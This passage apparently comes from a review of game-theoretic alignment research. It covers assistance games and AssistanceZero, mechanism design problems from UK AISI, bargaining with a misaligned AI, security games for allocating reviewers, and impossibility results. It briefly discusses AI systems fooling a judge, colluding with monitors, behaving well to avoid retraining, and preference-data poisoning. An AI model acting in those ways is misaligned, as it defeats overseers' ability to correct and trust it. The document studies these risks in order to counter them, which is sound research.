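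Laidlaw and colleagues say that people largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks because the two obstacles seemed insurmountable. That objection is specific enough to check. The founders also kept working on the problem. Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell worked on both the 2016 and 2025 papers, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell has offered a project on how well AI models infer users' goals through SPAR, a research mentoring programme.

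### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the obstacles still held in the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The number of possible houses exceeds 10^400, and each player has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any moment. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

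They first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. An assistant trained with PPO could build a house when given the plan, but learned to do almost nothing when the plan was hidden. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so doing nothing looked best. The shared reward also depended on the person's moves, which made it hard to tell which of the assistant's moves had helped.

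AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and the search uses both predictions to compare the assistant's possible actions. The table shows results with a simulated person on houses that were not in the training set.

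| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the person | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The simulated person also had to behave like a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, half with an expert helper, and compared eight models of how people build. A model that maximised its reward finished 99% of a house in ten minutes, whereas real players finished 80%. The most useful model combined imitation of the recorded players with planning, and finished 75%.

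With that model as the simulated person, AssistanceZero reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate the expert helper reduced them only to 241. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. Players liked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

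This is good evidence that the planning obstacle can be overcome, but it doesn't show that assistance games beat the standard method. Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with only the first stage of that method, imitation, because single moves, such as a step to the left, are hard to judge. The task was also unusually well defined, since every goal was a house, the goal never changed, and the score was exact.

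They suggest applying the approach to language models by treating chat messages as moves and written task descriptions as hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge would see the task description, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. It would still gain by fooling the judge, as in the debate experiments of Kenton and colleagues.

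### What economists can offer

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested people with private information will do what the designer wants. Information design deals with who learns what, and when. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, dated August 2025 by *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), sets out problems for both. When would a strategic AI system reveal what it knows? Can people get useful information from a system they know is trying to manipulate them? How can they stop an AI system from colluding with the one that monitors it?

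One of these problems starts from a 2015 theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll, which shows that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do gets the highest guaranteed profit by paying a fixed share of output. Suppose the share is 20%, and the employer knows of one project that would produce 100 and cost the worker 5. The worker would be paid 20 for it and gain 15 after the cost. The worker will choose something else only if it pays at least 15 on average, which means it must produce at least 75 on average. The employer keeps 80% of output, so its average profit is at least 60.

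As UK AISI points out, the theorem assumes that no available action could severely harm the employer. Suppose the worker has a costless alternative that produces 100 nine times out of ten and causes a loss of 10,000 the tenth time. If pay can't fall below zero, the worker earns 18 on average and prefers the alternative, while the employer loses 928. AISI wants to know which rule is best when an AI agent might have such an action. Economists' standard result excludes this case, which matters most for alignment, so it doesn't show that they have already answered the question.

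AISI also notes that developers can change an AI system's preferences through training, whereas economists usually take a person's preferences as given. This could help, but a system that knows this may behave well to avoid being changed.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications across all subjects, from 42 countries. One of the 60 grants went to Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, who helped develop the theory that AISI wants to apply. They will study how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences, and whether controlling what it remembers can improve its behaviour. In *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*, the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE, 2026) announces a grant to Smolin and Piotr Dworczak for work on misalignment, robustness and trust. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes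 Zhijing Jin's project to prove safety guarantees for groups of AI agents, which has $165,000 in funding for its first year.

Another project is about information elicitation, or getting people to report honestly what they know or want. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Benjamin Van Roy will study what data AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences.

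These economists had the tools long before 2025, and well-known ones took up the problem when a funder described it and offered money. This suggests they had stayed away more because the fields had little contact than because they thought the tools would fail. It is too early to expect many results.

AISI originally announced that applications for a second round would open in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The closure is very weak evidence against the research, because members of the team that ran the programme had left to found Resolution, which has several times as much money. Someone who didn't know this might think the funder had been disappointed.

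### Bargaining with a misaligned AI

The strands above mostly try to make an AI system helpful or honest. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), consider a capable AI system whose goals already conflict with ours. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Each cell lists the payoff to humans first, then the payoff to the AI system.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
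|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack, and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have got from peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they have more to gain from trade than from war.

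The proposal works only if it changes the payoffs enough. Suppose trade makes people and AI systems so dependent on each other that the payoff from a successful surprise attack falls from 5,000 to 2,500. Peace and war are then each stable if both sides expect it. A player does better by not attacking only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other won't attack either, and rights alone might not create that much trust.

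*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) draws on theories of war to explain why trust is hard. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100, the first would win a war 60% of the time, and each would suffer losses worth 20 by fighting. On average, war is worth 40 to the first and 20 to the second. A lottery for the territory with the same odds is worth 60 and 40, so both should prefer it. They may still fight because the loser can't be trusted to accept the result, or because each has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it. AI systems that can inspect each other's code might make more credible promises, but UK AISI warns that the same ability could help them collude against the people overseeing them.

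The conclusions of these models depend on invented payoffs. Nobody can measure the real payoffs yet, because no existing AI system has a bargaining position like the one Salib and Goldstein describe. You would expect this research direction to be quiet even if the approach were sound, since researchers can build more models but can't easily find out which is right.

### Where to send the inspectors

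Kim and colleagues propose borrowing Stackelberg security games, in which a defender with too few guards commits to a way of assigning them, and an attacker studies the assignment before choosing a target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to schedule patrols.

For AI, the guards would be reviewers or automated checks. Suppose an attacker who gets past review can do 9 units of harm in medicine or 3 in coding, and one reviewer can check only one area at a time. If the reviewer always checks medicine, the attacker chooses coding and does 3 units of harm. If the reviewer tosses a coin, the attacker chooses medicine and does 4.5 on average. The best policy is to choose at random, checking medicine 75% of the time and coding the rest, which limits expected harm to 2.25 whichever target the attacker picks.

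Kim and colleagues suggest using game theory to find corrupted human feedback in training data, assign reviewers before a model's release, and decide which model should handle which task. They mostly treat people and institutions as the strategic players, and don't assume that the AI system has goals. Researchers working on AI control also decide where to use limited oversight when models may be hostile, so some of this work may already exist under the name "AI control".

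The record in physical security is independent evidence that the approach is promising, but it doesn't guarantee success in AI. An airport can estimate the damage an attack on a terminal would cause. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalent figures for AI, such as the harm from one corrupted label, are hard to estimate, and that the games assume a very strong attacker.

### What the impossibility results rule out

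Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that you can't work out what someone wants from their behaviour alone. Suppose a person always takes the stairs. She may like the stairs and choose well. She may prefer the lift and reliably choose the opposite of what she wants. Or she may have no preference and act from habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer won't help. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the absurd explanations can be as simple as the sensible one.

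An assistance game therefore needs an assumption about how people turn their wants into actions. Laidlaw and colleagues could get one from data because they gave their five players a blueprint, so they knew what each player was trying to build. Nobody has a comparable record of what people want from life, or even from most conversations. This makes human modelling harder to overcome as an obstacle than planning, since a faster algorithm won't remove it.

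One response is to avoid inferring what people want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues that a slightly wrong estimate of someone's goal can lead to directly harmful behaviour, and instead trains assistants to increase a person's influence over what happens next.

Aran Nayebi's 2025 work identifies a different kind of limit. It models alignment as a problem in which a set of agents, including people, try to reach approximate agreement on a list of objectives, whereas AssistanceZero had one person and one objective. Nayebi proved that the communication the agents need grows with the number of agents and objectives, however intelligent and rational they are. With enough of either, agreement requires too much communication to be practical, so a designer would have to choose a limited set of objectives.

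Neither result discredits the area. They rule out methods that infer values with no assumptions and methods that cover everybody's values at once. Someone proposing a new assistance game should be able to say how it avoids both problems.

### Two objections to the whole approach

Some people doubt that game theory applies to language models, which may not have stable goals. Clifton concedes that an AI system's decisions might follow a complex set of habits that is hard to express as a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. This is a serious problem for bargaining, since you can't offer a deal to a system whose preferences change with the wording of the question. It matters less for assistance games, where the utility function belongs to the person and training pushes the assistant towards it, and for security games, which can assume a worst-case attacker without knowing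 its goals.

A second doubt is that an equilibrium seems to require players to know each other's goals, because each player's strategy must be the best reply to the others'. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a standard answer, the Harsanyi transformation, which adds an imaginary first move in which nature draws the person's goal at random. The robot then needs to know only the probabilities of the possible goals. But both players must agree on those probabilities, and real people and AI systems may not.

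Coordination is a problem too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that the best joint plan requires programming both players, which is impossible when one is a person. AssistanceZero avoids this by fixing a model of the person and finding the best response to it, so how well it works depends on how accurate that model is.

*Resolution (fka Sequent)* raises the related difficulty that a safe equilibrium is useless if practical training never reaches it. PPO's failure in Minecraft is a small example, because training settled on doing nothing even though a helpful strategy existed. This objection applies to every strand that relies on trained models, and experiments can test it.

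### A verdict for each strand

| Strand | Most likely explanation | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Active, with a reputation for being quiet that is out of date | Several teams leave and separately report that debaters always learn to exploit the judge |
| Cooperative AI | Small but established, and missed by searches for "alignment" | A closer look shows that its results concern only conflicts between people |
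| Assistance games | Blocked; the planning obstacle has lifted in one setting | A company reveals that it built a well-tuned language-model version and human feedback did better |
| Mechanism and information design | Overlooked until about 2025 | Economists tried earlier and found that the guarantees fail whenever catastrophic actions are possible |
| Human–AI bargaining | Blocked, because nobody can measure the payoffs | Present models turn out to keep or break agreements in ways that the payoffs predict |
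| Security games for AI | Probably overlooked | AI companies have tried optimised audits and found them no better than random checks |

The verdict on assistance games has the most support, because the obstacles appear in the papers and someone has tested whether they still hold. The verdict on security games has the least support, because it relies on one proposal and a good record elsewhere, and a company could have tried the idea without telling anyone.

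Security games would also take the fewest resources to test of any strand. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1% to 5% of preference data can noticeably change a model's behaviour. One team could corrupt 3% of a public dataset after seeing a rough description of how a second team planned to audit it. The second team would then compare an optimised audit with random checks and an ordinary filter for unusual answers, using each to inspect the same number of labels. If the optimised audit found no more harmful labels than random checks did, even with accurate estimates of the damage each label could do, the idea would have failed under favourable conditions.
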